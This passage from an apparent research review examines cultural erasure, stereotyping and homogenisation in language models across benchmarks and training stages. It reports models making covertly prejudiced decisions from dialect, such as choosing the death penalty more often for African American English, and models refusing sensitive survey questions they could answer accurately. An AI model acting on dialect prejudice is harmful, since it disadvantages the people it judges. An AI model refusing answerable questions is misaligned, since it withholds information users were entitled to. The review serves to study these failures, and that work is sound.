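The target of 50 on neutral prompts raises a similar problem. Someone who posts in Korean about a friend is much more likely to have a friend called Ji-woo than one called Valentina. A model that gave the two names equal probability would be far from the real frequencies, yet it would get a perfect neutral score. The CoCoA training moved Llama's neutral score from 43.4 to 50.3 by raising the probability of Western items more than that of local ones, which by this argument may have made the model worse. The argument is weaker for coffee, because many Koreans drink espresso at home.

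Naous and colleagues acknowledge that the right default depends on the user, since an Arabic speaker living abroad may prefer answers that fit the local culture. A better target would be based on what people who write in a language eat and drink, and what they name their children. Some countries publish official name statistics, but comparable figures for food are harder to find. The Camellia team used Korean and Chinese name statistics to replace Wikidata's outdated lists of first names.

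### Cultures without annotators

Every list depends on people who know the culture well enough to check it. Camellia covers languages for which the team could recruit native speakers, but some of its lists are still short. It has 189 Chinese drinks but only 11 Pakistani ones, and 602 Korean authors but only 24 Vietnamese ones. In a list of 11 drinks, one mistaken or unusual entry affects 9 percent of the comparisons.

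Camellia's sources also leave gaps. It took its items from Wikidata and the web corpus mC4, and Wikidata had 253 Indian dishes in Hindi but only 24 in Malayalam, a language with more than 30 million speakers. The team filled many of these gaps through translation, but mainly with dishes it had found in Hindi. A dish that people in Kerala cook every week but seldom write about online could be missing from the corpus, unknown to the model and absent from the test, so the model would lose no points for not knowing it.

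Large parts of some cultures have no test, as the benchmark counts for the Caribbean showed. If outsiders wrote the missing lists, they would probably choose the dishes and customs that tourists already know, and a model trained on travel writing could then score well.

Stereotype lists have the same limit. *StereoTales* (2026) points out that SeeGULL and SHADES test only stereotypes that somebody specified beforehand. It instead has models write stories in several languages and looks for traits that appear unusually often with particular groups. This can find associations that nobody listed, though people still have to judge which are harmful.

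## Testing for cultures that models leave out or reduce to one theme

To test for omission, auditors ask questions with many possible places as answers, such as which city to visit, and count the places the model never mentions. A prompt such as "My neighbor is Zambian" can't show whether a model would mention Zambia unprompted. To test for simplification, auditors name a place, leave the subject open and count the themes in the answers.

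### Themes in descriptions of 50 cities

Qadri and colleagues tested Google models once for omission and once for simplification. To test for simplification, they gave PaLM, a model with 540 billion parameters, five prompts about each of 50 cities, such as "Can you describe Lagos?" They collected ten replies to each prompt, for a total of 2,500 descriptions. Eleven professional data labellers in India marked which themes the descriptions contained, such as history or social issues. Three labellers read each description, and a theme counted if at least two marked it.

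The team mainly compared culture (art, architecture, museums) with economy (business, growth, poverty), because Western media have often portrayed the global north as a place of civilisation and the global south as a place to develop. PaLM's descriptions followed this pattern. European and North American cities scored highest on culture, and nine of the ten lowest-scoring cities were in Africa or Asia. Seven of the ten cities that scored highest on economy were also in Africa or Asia.

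The culture ranking is much stronger evidence than the economy ranking. Of the 50 cities, 23 are in Africa or Asia (24 with Istanbul), so ten cities drawn at random would include four or five of them on average. Nine or more would appear in only two or three draws out of a thousand, but seven or more would appear in about one in ten.

PaLM's descriptions of African cities contained the economy theme 19.96 percent of the time, significantly more often than its descriptions of cities on any other continent. They contained the culture theme 21.42 percent of the time, significantly less often than its descriptions of cities in Europe or the Americas. But they still mentioned culture slightly more often than economy, so PaLM didn't reduce African cities to economics.

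The wording of the prompts also makes the result harder to interpret. One of the five prompts was for "a few paragraphs about the culture of" the city, and it produced a fifth of the descriptions. That prompt could account for 20 of Africa's 21.42 percentage points. If so, PaLM rarely mentioned African culture unless it was prompted to.

Comparing two themes can't show whether a place has only one. A more direct measure is the effective number of themes, where $s_i$ is theme $i$'s share of all the themes marked for a place:

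$$\text{effective number of themes} = \frac{1}{\sum_i s_i^2}$$

If nine themes each have an equal share, the result is 9. If tourism has 80 percent and the other eight have 2.5 percent each, the result drops to about 1.6, even though all nine themes still appear.

PaLM is now a very old model, and in one reply it wrongly said that Tokyo's Narita airport is named after a former prime minister. A larger study, *Richer Output for Richer Countries* (2024), analysed more than 300,000 travel recommendations and stories from five models. Output about wealthier countries was more distinctive and named more places. For GPT-4, the number of places named in a story had a correlation of 0.5 with the country's GDP per person. Stories depicting hardship were 60 percent less common for high-income countries than for low-income ones. Some of that gap may be accurate, since poverty causes hardship, but a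 writer who asks for a story set in Malawi may not want one about hardship.

### Regions that never get recommended

To test for omission, Qadri and colleagues asked PaLM 2 questions such as "I like museums. Which city should I visit?" The questions covered seven interests: architecture, art, cultural experiences, history, museums, a spiritual journey and "authentic places". The team collected ten answers to each question in each of four settings (a direct query, an information chatbot and two educational assistants), for a total of 280.

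| Region | Answers naming it | Different cities | Most common city |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Southern Europe | 48.9% | 10 | Rome (39%) |
| Western Europe | 41.1% | 4 | Paris (94%) |
| Eastern Asia | 40.7% | 7 | Tokyo (49%) |
| Northern Europe | 27.9% | 1 | London (100%) |
| North America | 21.8% | 9 | New York (67%) |
| Central America | 12.1% | 3 | Mexico City (91%) |
| Southern Asia | 8.9% | 8 | Varanasi (68%) |
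| South-eastern Asia | 7.9% | 7 | Bangkok (67%) |
| Eastern Europe | 7.9% | 3 | Prague (73%) |
| Western Asia | 7.5% | 3 | Jerusalem (79%) |
| Southern Africa | 4.3% | 1 | Cape Town (100%) |
| South America | 4.3% | 3 | Buenos Aires (42%) |
| Northern Africa | 2.9% | 5 | Marrakech (60%) |
| Australia and New Zealand | 2.9% | 1 | Sydney (100%) |
| Central, Eastern and Western Africa, Central Asia, the Caribbean, Melanesia, Micronesia, Polynesia | 0% | 0 | none |

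London was the only Northern European city that PaLM 2 recommended. It never recommended Stockholm or Dublin, just as it never recommended Accra. It recommended five cities in Northern Africa, but only about eight answers mentioned the region. Australia and New Zealand did no better, even though both are rich and mostly English-speaking.

Southern Asia did well only for spiritual journeys, and Eastern Europe appeared only for architecture, so the choice of interests affects which regions go missing. Two of the seven interests were art and museums, and none was wildlife, music, food or beaches. A question about beaches might well have brought in the Caribbean.

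The number of regions left out also depends on the length of the answer. An answer that names one city omits 21 of the 22 regions, even if the model is fair. A direct query could produce a single word, such as "Paris", while one educational assistant listed five cities.

### What zero out of 280 can show

Suppose a model recommends a region with probability $p$ each time. The chance that the region is missing from $n$ independent answers is $(1-p)^n$. To find the highest rate that is still compatible with a count of zero, auditors usually set this chance to 5 percent:

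$$(1-p)^{280} = 0.05 \quad\Rightarrow\quad p = 1 - 0.05^{1/280} \approx 0.011$$

A quick approximation is $3/n$. The zero for Western Africa is therefore consistent with a model that never recommends the region, but also with one that recommends it in 1 percent of answers, which would still be a lot of recommendations across millions of users.

The 1.1 percent limit applies to the average over the team's 28 combinations of question and setting. Each combination has only ten answers, so even if none of them includes Western Africa, the rate for that combination could be as high as 26 percent.

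Drawing conclusions about travel questions in general is harder still, because ten answers to the same prompt tend to be alike. Statisticians describe this with the intraclass correlation, $\rho$. It is 0 if answers to the same prompt resemble each other no more than answers to different prompts do, and 1 if they always agree on whether to name the region. With ten answers per prompt, the equivalent number of independent answers is roughly:

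$$n_{\text{eff}} = \frac{280}{1 + 9\rho}$$

| Intraclass correlation | Equivalent independent answers | Highest rate compatible with zero |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 0 | 280 | 1.1% |
| 0.1 | 147 | 2.0% |
| 0.2 | 100 | 3.0% |
| 0.5 | 51 | 5.7% |
| 1 | 28 | 10.1% |

Nobody can estimate $\rho$ for a region that never appeared, but Southern Asia's strong dependence on one of the seven interests suggests that it isn't small. I would put the limit at a few percent. Adding new interests would lower it more than taking extra samples of the old ones.

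Whether a few percent matters depends on the reference share. Eastern Africa has about 6 percent of the world's population, so if population is the reference, its absence is hard to explain by chance unless the answers within each setting were nearly identical. Micronesia, with about half a million people, would probably be missing from 280 recommendations drawn in proportion to population.

### Reading small probabilities directly

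Auditors who can read a model's probabilities can identify countries it underrepresents, even if it sometimes mentions them. In *Geographical Erasure in Language Generation*, Schwöbel, Golebiowski and colleagues (2023) measured the probability that ten base models gave to each of 127 countries after "I live in" and 954 variations on it, and compared it with the country's share of the world's English speakers. They counted a country as erased if its share of speakers was more than three times its probability.

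Twenty-two countries met this definition for at least one model, and five (Eswatini, Madagascar, Nigeria, Pakistan and Uganda) met it for all ten. GPT-2 rated "I live in Canada" nine times as likely as "I live in Pakistan", though Pakistan has almost four times as many English speakers.

The team also added up the gaps for the erased countries into a score, where 0 means no gap. GPT-NeoX scored 0.46 against the population figures but 0.08 against the frequency of country names in the Pile, its training corpus. Its probabilities were thus much closer to how often the corpus names each country than to how many English speakers live there. This is a correlation, and GPT-NeoX is small by current standards, but the team could compare the model with its own training corpus, which few audits can do.

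As in Camellia, each extra token in a name lowers its score. The baseline is also debatable, because people who write "I live in" online are a self-selected group, and many English speakers in Pakistan would write that sentence in Urdu.

### Open questions about food, festivals and sport

*Scaling Cultural Resources for Improving Generative Models*, by Stepanyan, Verma and colleagues (2026), extends the search for missing cultures beyond travel. The team built SCALE, a list of cultural items from 29 countries. They took items from Wikidata, had Gemini 1.5 Pro propose more, and asked people in nine of the countries for items that are hard to find online. Local annotators checked the 30 percent of Gemini's proposals that were least popular in web searches. The team kept an item if one of three annotators accepted it.

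They then asked Gemini 2.5 Pro and GPT-4o 35 questions that name no country, such as "I am craving dessert, what dishes can you suggest to me?", and matched the answers against the list. The scores below are averages over seven topics.

| Country | Gemini 2.5 Pro | GPT-4o |
| --- | --- | --- |
| United States | 63% | 53% |
| Argentina | 37% | 38% |
| China | 34% | 42% |
| India | 33% | 39% |
| France | 23% | 25% |
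| Japan | 15% | 22% |
| Ghana | 9% | 14% |
| Indonesia | 6% | 7% |
| Nigeria | 3% | 5% |
| Armenia | 3% | 4% |

The United States scores well above the other countries, but India and China score higher than France, so these results don't show a general preference for the West. Models' responses did lean Western when Culture-Gen's prompts named no nationality. In *LUCid* (2026), models were given questions that depend on the user's location, and they mostly assumed an American or Western one instead of asking. In *Metaphors We Compute By* (2026), the metaphors for time and death that models wrote when no culture was named were closer to their metaphors for American culture than to those for some other cultures, but their metaphors for success were closer to those for some non-American cultures.

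The zeros in SCALE are weaker evidence than Qadri and colleagues' zeros. SCALE's published fractions are multiples of 0.04, which implies 25 answers per topic, or five for each of five questions. Even if those answers were independent, a country that appeared in none of them could still have a true rate of up to 11 percent, and the answers don't look independent. Of Gemini's 114 scores above zero, 32 are exactly 0.20, the score a country would get if it appeared in all five answers to one question and in no others. Iran's whole score comes from five answers about festivals.

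Matching answers against a list causes other problems. GPT-4o scored 60 percent on festivals for each of Iran, Ethiopia and the United Arab Emirates, probably because a shared holiday such as Eid counts for all of them. By this method, Gemini's answers about athletes included a Colombian 96 percent of the time, as often as an American and three times as often as a Portuguese. Some names probably matched the wrong country, since Cristiano Ronaldo is Portuguese and very famous. Gemini scored zero on clothing for the United States, possibly because people don't list jeans as an American cultural item.

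### What disappears when models rewrite text

Models can also remove signs of a culture from text they edit. In *When AI Writes, Whose Voice Remains?*, Navneet, Chandra and Zhang (2026) had five small open models polish emails, social media posts and news articles, and looked for 108 markers of Indian, Singaporean and Nigerian English. In one example, "Kindly do the needful & revert back at the earliest" became "Please complete the task & respond promptly."

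| Type of marker | Example | Removed when asked to make the text "more professional" |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Politeness and social position | "Respected sir" | 71.5% |
| Grammar | "discuss about" | 56.3% |
| Vocabulary | "do the needful" | 37.1% |
| All | | 53.1% |

The study's headline figure is much lower, at 10.26 percent, apparently because it averages over all 1,490 texts. These contain only 624 markers in total, so at least 866 texts had none. The 53.1 percent figure is the better guide to what happens to markers that are present.

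Asking the models to preserve "cultural voice" reduced the average loss by 29 percent compared with the "more professional" prompt. Qwen3-8B kept the most markers of the five models, but its output was the least similar in meaning to the original. A model that quotes the original before commenting on it would produce the same pattern.

The study doesn't show how much American phrasing the same models remove. A request for professional wording would probably also change "Hey guys" or "touch base", so models can be shown to treat Indian English differently only if they remove more Indian expressions than American ones. Navneet and colleagues also didn't ask speakers of these varieties which changes they minded. An Indian manager might want to keep "Respected sir" but be glad to have "discuss about" corrected.

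Other evidence also suggests that rewriting makes texts more alike. *Can We Still Trace L1 Signals?* (2026) found that model rewriting weakened the traces of authors' native languages in research abstracts, though it treats this result as an upper limit because real authors seldom have a model rewrite everything. Asking a model for a particular variety of English can cause the opposite problem. In *Generative AI and linguistic diversity in academic writing and publishing* (2026), linguists describe asking ChatGPT for a Nigerian English version of an academic text and getting something close to Nigerian Pidgin. This simplifies Nigerian English by replacing its range with its most recognisable form.

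*Which India Survives Translation?* tested whether models keep three Indian traditions apart: the Pabuji epic of Rajasthan, classical Tamil Sangam poetry and Bengali folk tales. Claude Sonnet and Gemini wrote 54 stories, and an embedding model measured how similar these were to authentic passages and to each other, where 1 means the embeddings point in the same direction. On average, each model's stories were closer to the tradition they were meant to follow (0.55 to 0.66) than to the other two (0.41 to 0.56). But the average embeddings of each model's stories for different traditions were also fairly similar to each other (0.52 to 0.66), which the paper calls partial homogenisation.

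That conclusion depends on how similar the authentic traditions are to each other on the same scale, which the paper doesn't report. If they also score about 0.6, the models haven't homogenised them. Averaging several stories before comparing them also tends to raise the similarity, because differences between individual stories cancel out.

Stories generated from Hindi, Tamil or Bengali prompts scored 0.11 to 0.27 lower than those from English prompts. This gap probably reflects the measurement more than the stories, because the authentic passages were English translations and the embedding model was trained mainly on English, so even a perfect Bengali tale could score badly.

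The paper also summarises a stronger experiment by Agarwal and colleagues (2025), in which Indian and American participants wrote with the same AI suggestions. The similarity between the two groups' texts rose from 0.48 to 0.54, almost entirely because the Indian participants' writing became more American.

### When is it reasonable to leave a place out?

*Invisible to the Machine* (Pitenin, 2026) compares AI recommendations with a full list of 4,776 cafés, restaurants and bars in two parts of Bali. Four AI assistants with web search answered 96 questions repeatedly over a week. They made 12,439 recommendations but never named 85.6 percent of the venues. Any short answer leaves out most venues, but the same number of random picks would have left only about 7 percent unnamed over the whole test.

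A venue's star rating didn't predict whether an assistant would name it, but its online presence did. The odds were 1.92 times as high for venues with their own website and 1.64 times as high for those with more reviews. Pitenin's company, which has a commercial interest in the subject, funded the study, and the data can't show that building a website would help. Still, the result suggests a useful test for cultures. A model's omissions are harder to defend if the places it leaves out suit the question as well as those it names and differ mainly in how much people have written about them.

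In *On Defining Erasure Harms for NLP*, Liu, Goel and colleagues (2026) argue that auditors should describe a better answer before they call an omission erasure. The better answer has to draw on knowledge that the output should reflect. For example, a summary can't erase somebody's nationality if the original article never gave it. The better answer must also do less to repeat some unjust pattern, which the auditor has to name.

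By this standard, Qadri and colleagues clearly describe the pattern, the West's long habit of treating itself as the home of culture, but don't make clear what a better answer would be. Liu and colleagues infer that a better answer would give an equal amount of cultural information for every country. They find the reverse problem in the work on "I live in", which has an exact target but doesn't explain why a model's probabilities should match the distribution of English speakers.

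For museums, a better answer might draw on all cities with a major collection. A model could then reasonably leave out Micronesia, but rarely naming Cairo would need explaining. Using tourist arrivals as the baseline would preserve the existing inequality, because a model that matched them perfectly would still send few people to places that few people visit. *Web search in Latin America* (2026) cites research showing that models already recommend popular destinations too often.

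Auditors can learn more about omissions by varying the question. SCALE includes both requests for dishes "high in protein" and requests to learn about "local festivals around the world". Ghana's absence from the protein answers is unremarkable, but its absence from every long list of the world's festivals would be much better evidence of erasure. Asking directly about art in Accra or Dakar would show whether the model can give information about these cities but leaves them out of general answers, or has little information about them.

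Another test compares a model's answers to users in different places. Paris is a sensible suggestion for an art lover in Lyon with a free weekend. If the model gives the same answer to an art lover in Lagos with a free weekend, and never mentions the galleries in Lagos, the need to keep the list short doesn't justify the omission.

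## What training after the web text changes

Auditors tested many of the models in the last three sections after post-training had altered what the models learned from the web. Post-training usually starts with supervised fine-tuning, in which a model learns to imitate example answers to instructions. In preference tuning, it learns to favour answers that people or another model rated higher. Many developers then add reinforcement learning on problems whose answers a program can check, such as maths problems. These stages can make a model's answers less varied, stop it from giving some answers, or move its answers closer to one country's opinions.

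### How much culture the later data contains

*The Culture Funnel* (Sahu, Mofakhami and colleagues, 2026), from the AI company Cohere's research lab, measured how much cultural content appears in the data at each stage of training. The researchers used a language model to tag 5.6 million samples from ten datasets. A sample counted as cultural if it involved cultural facts, values, social behaviour or stereotypes, or a looser reference such as a price in rupees.

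| Dataset | Contents | Cultural samples |
| --- | --- | --- |
| CulturaX | web pages for pretraining | 65% |
| Dolci Instruct | instructions for fine-tuning | 12% |
| UltraFeedback | prompts for preference tuning | 18% |
| OpenThoughts | reasoning problems | 0.8% |
| ShareLM | users' conversations with AI | 24% |
| PRISM | preference data from a multilingual community | 50% |
| Aya | instructions written by a multilingual community | 68% |

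Sahu and colleagues call the drop after pretraining a "culture funnel", though the share doesn't fall steadily and is higher in the preference data than in the instruction data. They attribute much of the drop to subject matter. Maths makes up 42 percent of the Dolci samples and 89 percent of OpenThoughts, but less than 0.1 percent of the web pages.

The change in subject matter explains only about 14 to 30 points of the 53-point drop in cultural share from CulturaX to Dolci, depending on the calculation. If each subject in Dolci had the same cultural share as on the web, the total would be 35 percent, and the change of subjects would account for about 30 points. If Dolci kept its own cultural share for each subject but had the web's mix of subjects, the total would be 26 percent, and the change would account for 14. The rest of the drop occurs within subjects. In the humanities and arts,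 for example, the cultural share falls from 88 to 49 percent.

The drop within subjects is hard to interpret because the team tagged whole web pages but only the prompts in the later data. A long page about bicycle repair may well mention a festival or a local custom somewhere. A request for a wedding speech may mention no culture, even if the example answer refers to a best man and a white dress. The team assumes that a good answer to a cultural prompt will also be cultural, but answers to prompts that mention no culture can be cultural too.

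A fairer comparison uses only datasets in which the team tagged the user's side. In those, 24 percent of real conversations were cultural, compared with 12 percent of Dolci. The team left code and tool use out of the Dolci sample, so the full dataset's share is probably lower. Instruction data therefore seems to contain less cultural content than people's actual requests, but the difference is much smaller than the one between 65 and 12 percent.

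The 65 percent figure also depends on how the team sampled languages. The team took 100,000 English pages and 10,000 in each other language, so English made up only about 12 percent of the sample. The cultural share rose as the team added the first few languages to English, then levelled off, so an English-heavy corpus would probably have a lower cultural share.

People also disagreed about what counts as cultural, as they did for FineWeb-CLaR. Three annotators per language labelled 100 Aya prompts in English, Arabic, French, Hindi, Korean and two forms of Chinese. Their agreement on the culture tag, measured by Krippendorff's alpha (0 is chance, 1 is perfect), ranged from 0.24 to 0.57. The tagger's agreement with the majority ranged from 0.11 to 0.61. Some of these disagreements may have been about the type of culture, which wouldn't affect the totals. But the annotators checked only prompts,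 so nobody knows how strict the tagger was with long web pages.

None of this could close the gap between the web pages and the reasoning problems, but the gap between the web pages and the instruction data may be much smaller than it looks. The datasets also come from the training of more than one model. Sahu and colleagues say they don't know how much of what a model learned in pretraining it later forgets.

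### One country per language

People agreed much better on which place a text was about. Within a language, most of the cultural text often concerns one country:

| Language | Most frequent places in its cultural web pages |
| --- | --- |
| Portuguese | Brazil 74%, Portugal 11%, United States 1% |
| Amharic | Ethiopia 73%, Turkey 3%, Eritrea 2% |
| German | Germany 63%, Austria 9%, Switzerland 6% |
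| Spanish | Spain 32%, Mexico 13%, Argentina 13% |
| Arabic | Egypt 19%, Saudi Arabia 11%, Morocco 6% |
| English | United States 18%, India 8%, United Kingdom 4% |

Population explains some of this, since most Portuguese speakers live in Brazil. But Spain has only about a tenth of the world's native Spanish speakers, which gives it a representation ratio of roughly 3. The five most frequent places in Portuguese include the United States, Spain and France, but not Angola or Mozambique.

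The ranking across all languages is less reliable. India came first, and the top 50 places included only one country each from Africa, North America and South America. India probably gained from having many languages that each supplied 10,000 pages, while Spain and all of Spanish-speaking Latin America shared 10,000. This difference can't explain why India also came first in Dolci, which the team sampled differently.

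### Putting culture back

Sahu and colleagues then tried two ways of improving Tiny Aya, a small multilingual model with 3.35 billion parameters. They translated part of Dolci into 66 languages, producing 3.1 million samples. First they trained the finished model, Tiny Aya Global, further on only the 15 percent of samples tagged as cultural. Separately, they trained the base model on all the samples, with and without markers that gave each sample's subject, task, place, language and type of culture. They randomly removed many of the markers so that the model wouldn't depend on them.

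| Test | Finished model, before and after cultural data | Base model, trained without and with markers |
| --- | --- | --- |
| NormAd (social norms) | 70.8 → 71.0 | 65.4 → 73.4 |
| BLEnD (everyday knowledge) | 32.8 → 32.0 | 30.0 → 29.0 |
| BBQ (stereotypes) | 67.0 → 67.0 | 41.3 → 47.3 |
| MGSM (maths) | 60.1 → 55.1 | 55.1 → 55.1 |
| Global MMLU (general knowledge) | 53.5 → 51.9 | 44.9 → 47.2 |

Selecting the cultural samples barely helped on the cultural tests and made the model worse at maths. Markers raised scores on NormAd by 8 points and BBQ by 6, but not on BLEnD, which makes sense because markers add no new facts. Cohere Labs' *The Culture Funnel* (2026), a blog post about the paper, describes markers as making cultural content more explicit without making the data "more cultural".

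The gain on NormAd depends on whether the model reasons before it answers. The 8-point gain came from multilingual prompts that the model answered directly. When it reasoned step by step first, markers lowered its score from 68.6 to 64.7. In English, they raised the score by 2.8 points without reasoning and lowered it by 3.7 with reasoning. This matters because current models often reason before they answer.

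Each result comes from a single training run, and no run tested the culture marker without the others. The tagger's instructions also included example items from NormAd and BBQ, which may have made the markers especially suited to those tests. On BBQ, the model with markers still scored almost 20 points below Tiny Aya Global, which had no markers.

### Answers become more alike

*The Limits of Simulated Societies* (Ziaei, 2026) reports the clearest test of how post-training reduces the variety in a model's answers. It follows Llama 3.1 70B through the stages that turned it into Tülu 3. Ziaei gave each version short descriptions of real people from 12 countries and had it predict their answers to six World Values Survey questions. Ziaei then compared the spread of the predictions with the spread of the real answers, using the ratio of their standard deviations. A ratio of 1 means that the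 predictions vary as much as the real answers do.

| Version | Correct answers | Spread compared with people |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Base model | 50.3% | 1.22 |
| After supervised fine-tuning | 51.2% | 0.59 |
| After preference tuning | 49.7% | 0.64 |
| After reinforcement learning | 50.6% | 0.60 |
| Preference-tuned version, then trained on survey answers | 57.9% | 0.50 |

Supervised fine-tuning halved the spread of the model's answers and hardly improved accuracy. Training on survey answers improved accuracy but narrowed the spread again, most severely for Nigeria, where the standard deviation of the model's answers fell to 0.11 times that of Nigerians' answers. The ratios for rich Western countries were between 0.70 and 0.87.

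The base model is an imperfect point of comparison because its answers varied more than people's. It also completed a text, while the later versions answered in a chat format, and this difference could account for some of the change. Every version gave only its most likely answer. Ziaei found that more random sampling hardly restored the spread, but tested this only on models already trained on survey answers.

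*Aligned but Flattened* (2026) also found that training meant to improve cultural alignment made models' answers less varied. The trained models leaned heavily towards the most popular answer, which 39 percent of people had chosen. One version of Qwen-3 favoured an answer even in contexts where only 6 percent of people had given it. So if a chatbot gives the same answer for every Nigerian, the web text it was trained on may have been more varied.

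### Whose English and whose opinions

Post-training can also help some groups more than others. *Unintended Impacts of LLM Alignment on Global Representation* (Ryan, Held and Yang, 2024) compared nine versions of Llama 2 and Mistral, all with seven billion parameters and now well out of date. In one test, the models read conversations from a word-guessing game and had to name the secret word. Fine-tuning Mistral into OpenChat raised its accuracy by 36 points for American players, 28 for Nigerians and 20 for Indians. The largest gap between groups grew from about 1 point to 17.

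Accuracy improved for all three groups after this training. The base models had treated the groups almost equally mainly because they could hardly do the task, with accuracy of about 5 to 8 percent. The result still shows that learning to follow instructions mostly in one kind of English doesn't carry over equally to others.

Ryan and colleagues also compared the models' answers to 245 survey questions with those of people in seven countries. Llama 2's answers were 2.5 points closer to Nigerian opinion than to American opinion before the later training, and 3.5 points closer to American opinion after it. The answers of all the models they tested moved towards American opinion relative to opinion in Nigeria, Jordan and China, but changed little relative to opinion in Germany and Australia.

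Training after the web text improved reading comprehension in most of the nine languages tested and never reduced it significantly, even though the developers mainly aimed to build English assistants. About 13 percent of the instruction data for one model, Tülu 2, was in languages other than English. Only 71 examples in that data were in Bengali, and every chat model got worse at finding answers in Bengali passages.

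Ryan and colleagues tested the reward model used to train Starling, which is the program that scored its answers during preference tuning. They had the reward model score different countries as answers to 554 questions from Reddit, such as which country has the best flag. For 19 countries in Gallup polls, its ranking closely matched Americans' opinions, with correlations of 0.93 for 2017 and 0.85 for 2023. But training Starling with these scores didn't give it the same ranking, and its preferences stayed close to those of other models built on Mistral. The team concludes that post-training has little influence on subjects that its prompts don't cover, so a model's associations there may still come mostly from pretraining.

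Newer studies agree that supervised fine-tuning has a large effect, but not that the effect always goes in the same direction. *Value Drifts* (2025) found that this stage largely set the models' stances on topics such as climate change, while preference tuning on UltraFeedback changed them very little. In *Whose Norms?* (2026), post-training made Llama more likely to put personal preferences ahead of cultural norms, but made DeepSeek and Mistral follow the norms more.

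### Prejudice that outlasts the polite answer

In *AI generates covertly racist decisions about people based on their dialect*, Hofmann, Kalluri and colleagues (2024) tested whether human feedback removes a stereotype or only stops a model from stating it. They adapted a linguistics method in which people hear the same message in two varieties of a language and judge the speaker. The models read tweets in African American English and versions with the same meaning in Standard American English, as well as unpaired tweets. Using prompts that never mentioned race, the team then measured how likely the models were to describe the writer with words such as "lazy" or "intelligent".

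GPT-3.5 was trained with human feedback, unlike GPT-3. The table compares how favourable the two models' strongest associations were, on a scale from −2 to 2.

| Prompt | GPT-3 | GPT-3.5 |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Names African Americans | 0.22 | 1.05 |
| Shows only the dialect | −1.15 | −1.03 |

Training after the web text made the models' open stereotypes much more positive but didn't significantly change the hidden ones. Across all the models tested, the hidden prejudice also affected decisions. In hypothetical murder trials, the models chose the death penalty in 27.7 percent of cases when the defendant's statement was in African American English and 22.8 percent when it was in Standard American English.

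Hofmann and colleagues suggest that developers use filtering and feedback to remove racism they recognise, but do nothing about prejudice against a dialect. Web text contains plenty of that prejudice, including parodies of African American English. The explanation is plausible, but the comparison of GPT-3 with GPT-3.5 does not isolate the effect of human feedback, because the models also differed in other ways. The comparison also used only nine prompts, so it could have missed a modest change.

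Later tests show that the problem persists in models newer than GPT-3.5. In *Side-by-side Comparison Amplifies Dialect Bias in Language Models*, Kondapally, Smerdon and colleagues (2026) had Llama 3.1 8B, DeepSeek-V3 and a small GPT-4-series model rate paired tweets on 12 traits. When the models saw one tweet at a time, they generally rated those in African American English as less articulate and less sophisticated, although most differences were small or moderate. When they saw both versions together, the differences grew, by about half on average for DeepSeek. This is worrying for anyone who uses a model to rank job applicants.

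The team also trained Llama to give both versions the same rating. This reduced the rating difference for only about half the traits and increased it for others.

*Large Language Models Discriminate Against Speakers of German Dialects* (Bui, Holtermann and colleagues, 2025) found bias against dialect writers in all ten models tested, including GPT-5 Mini. Llama 3.1 70B, for example, consistently steered them towards jobs that need less education. Germans tend to see dialect speakers as friendly, but in a word-matching test the models linked them with unfriendliness. Post-trained models can therefore stereotype a group more harshly than the public does.

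Both teams found that naming the dialect often increased the bias, and they present this as contradicting Hofmann and colleagues. But Hofmann and colleagues named a racial group, while the later prompts named a dialect. If post-training mainly targets well-known forms of racism, a model could easily avoid bias when a prompt names "African Americans" and still show it when a prompt names "Bavarian dialect".

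*Aligned but Blind* (2025) offers another reason hidden bias can survive. In word-association tests, alignment reduced open racial bias but made models more likely to link "black" with guilt and weapons. The aligned models seemed to treat the word as a colour, so their safeguards against racial bias didn't apply. When the prompts included names that signalled race, the aligned models showed less hidden bias.

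### Answers a model has but won't give

A model's refusal to answer can hide accurate information as well as prejudice. In *The Alignment Veto*, Zahraei, Tur and colleagues (2025) asked 26 models survey questions about 16 countries in the Middle East and North Africa. They focused on 29 questions about sensitive subjects such as homosexuality and domestic violence. When a model refused to answer, the researchers read the probabilities it gave to the possible answers at that moment.

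These hidden answers scored 0.718 on a scale where 1 matches the national survey average, while answers that models gave openly to sensitive questions scored 0.690. The difference is small, and some of it may be due to question difficulty, since the two groups contain different questions. The average difference also did not persist on a wider set of 222 questions. Still, models evidently often refuse to answer when they have a reasonable estimate of what people think.

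Refusals became more common as post-training went on. For the largest Olmo 3 model, the refusal rate on sensitive questions rose from 9 percent after supervised fine-tuning to 19 percent after preference tuning and 36 percent after reinforcement learning. The answers it did give were no less accurate. Across the models, sensitive questions about Palestine had the highest refusal rate but also the most accurate answers, so counting refusals as ignorance would badly understate what models know about it.

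Some failures were errors rather than suppressed correct answers. Zahraei and colleagues classed 11 of the 29 questions as suppressed, but on nine others, mostly about gender equality, models answered readily and got people's views wrong. Safety training also doesn't inevitably lead to refusals, since GPT-5 was the most accurate model on sensitive questions and refused them barely more often than harmless ones.

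### Studying training instead of patching the result

In *Don't Just "Fix it in Post"*, Biderman, Khan and colleagues (2026) argue that researchers should study why models develop unwanted behaviour during training instead of only correcting it afterwards. One of their examples is the image generator DALL-E 2, which drew mostly white men when asked for a "CEO". OpenAI responded by secretly adding words such as "Black" or "female" to users' prompts. The pictures became more varied, but the model's associations stayed the same.

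Biderman and colleagues want researchers to be able to predict a model's behaviour from its training setup, then to correct training while it is under way, and eventually to design training that gives the intended result. Researchers can already forecast a model's overall prediction error, but nobody can yet say in advance which communities a model will misrepresent, or how its training data and post-training will affect the outcome. Biderman and colleagues therefore list cultural erasure as an open problem. Balancing the data isn't enough to solve it, and they cite work on image generators showing that matching the share of women in the training data to the share wanted in the output doesn't produce that share.

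One objection is that people are using these models now and can't wait for a theory. Biderman and colleagues accept that quick fixes are often necessary, but argue that relying on them leads to the same failures repeatedly. The dialect studies support this argument, since later models still show a prejudice that earlier corrections missed. Ziaei's results complicate the argument, because the loss of variety appeared during post-training, and better pretraining data alone wouldn't have prevented that loss.

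This research needs models whose developers publish versions from several stages of training, as Ai2 does for Olmo 3. An auditor could give each version Culture-Gen's prompts about a neighbour and see when dishes disappear from the answers or "traditional" becomes more common. This inexpensive experiment would separate the effects of the later stages from what the base model had already learned.

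## What model outputs can and cannot show about the corpus

Auditors who can't read a model's training text may try to infer its contents from the model's answers. *CARTE* (2026), for example, tested what models from three families know about the regions of France, and found that they knew the capital region and national matters better than the other regions. Because the ranking was similar in every family, *CARTE* concludes that it reflects how well the pretraining data covers each region.

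When model families agree, the result is unlikely to be a quirk of one developer's models. But all the models answered the same questions, so they would also agree if the questions about Paris were easier. Al Ghussin and colleagues list missing text as only one of several reasons why a model might fail on a culture. The others are weak benchmarks, a poor match with the community in question, and reliance on surface associations.

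### Four combinations of text and output

| | Culture present in the output | Culture absent from the output |
| --- | --- | --- |
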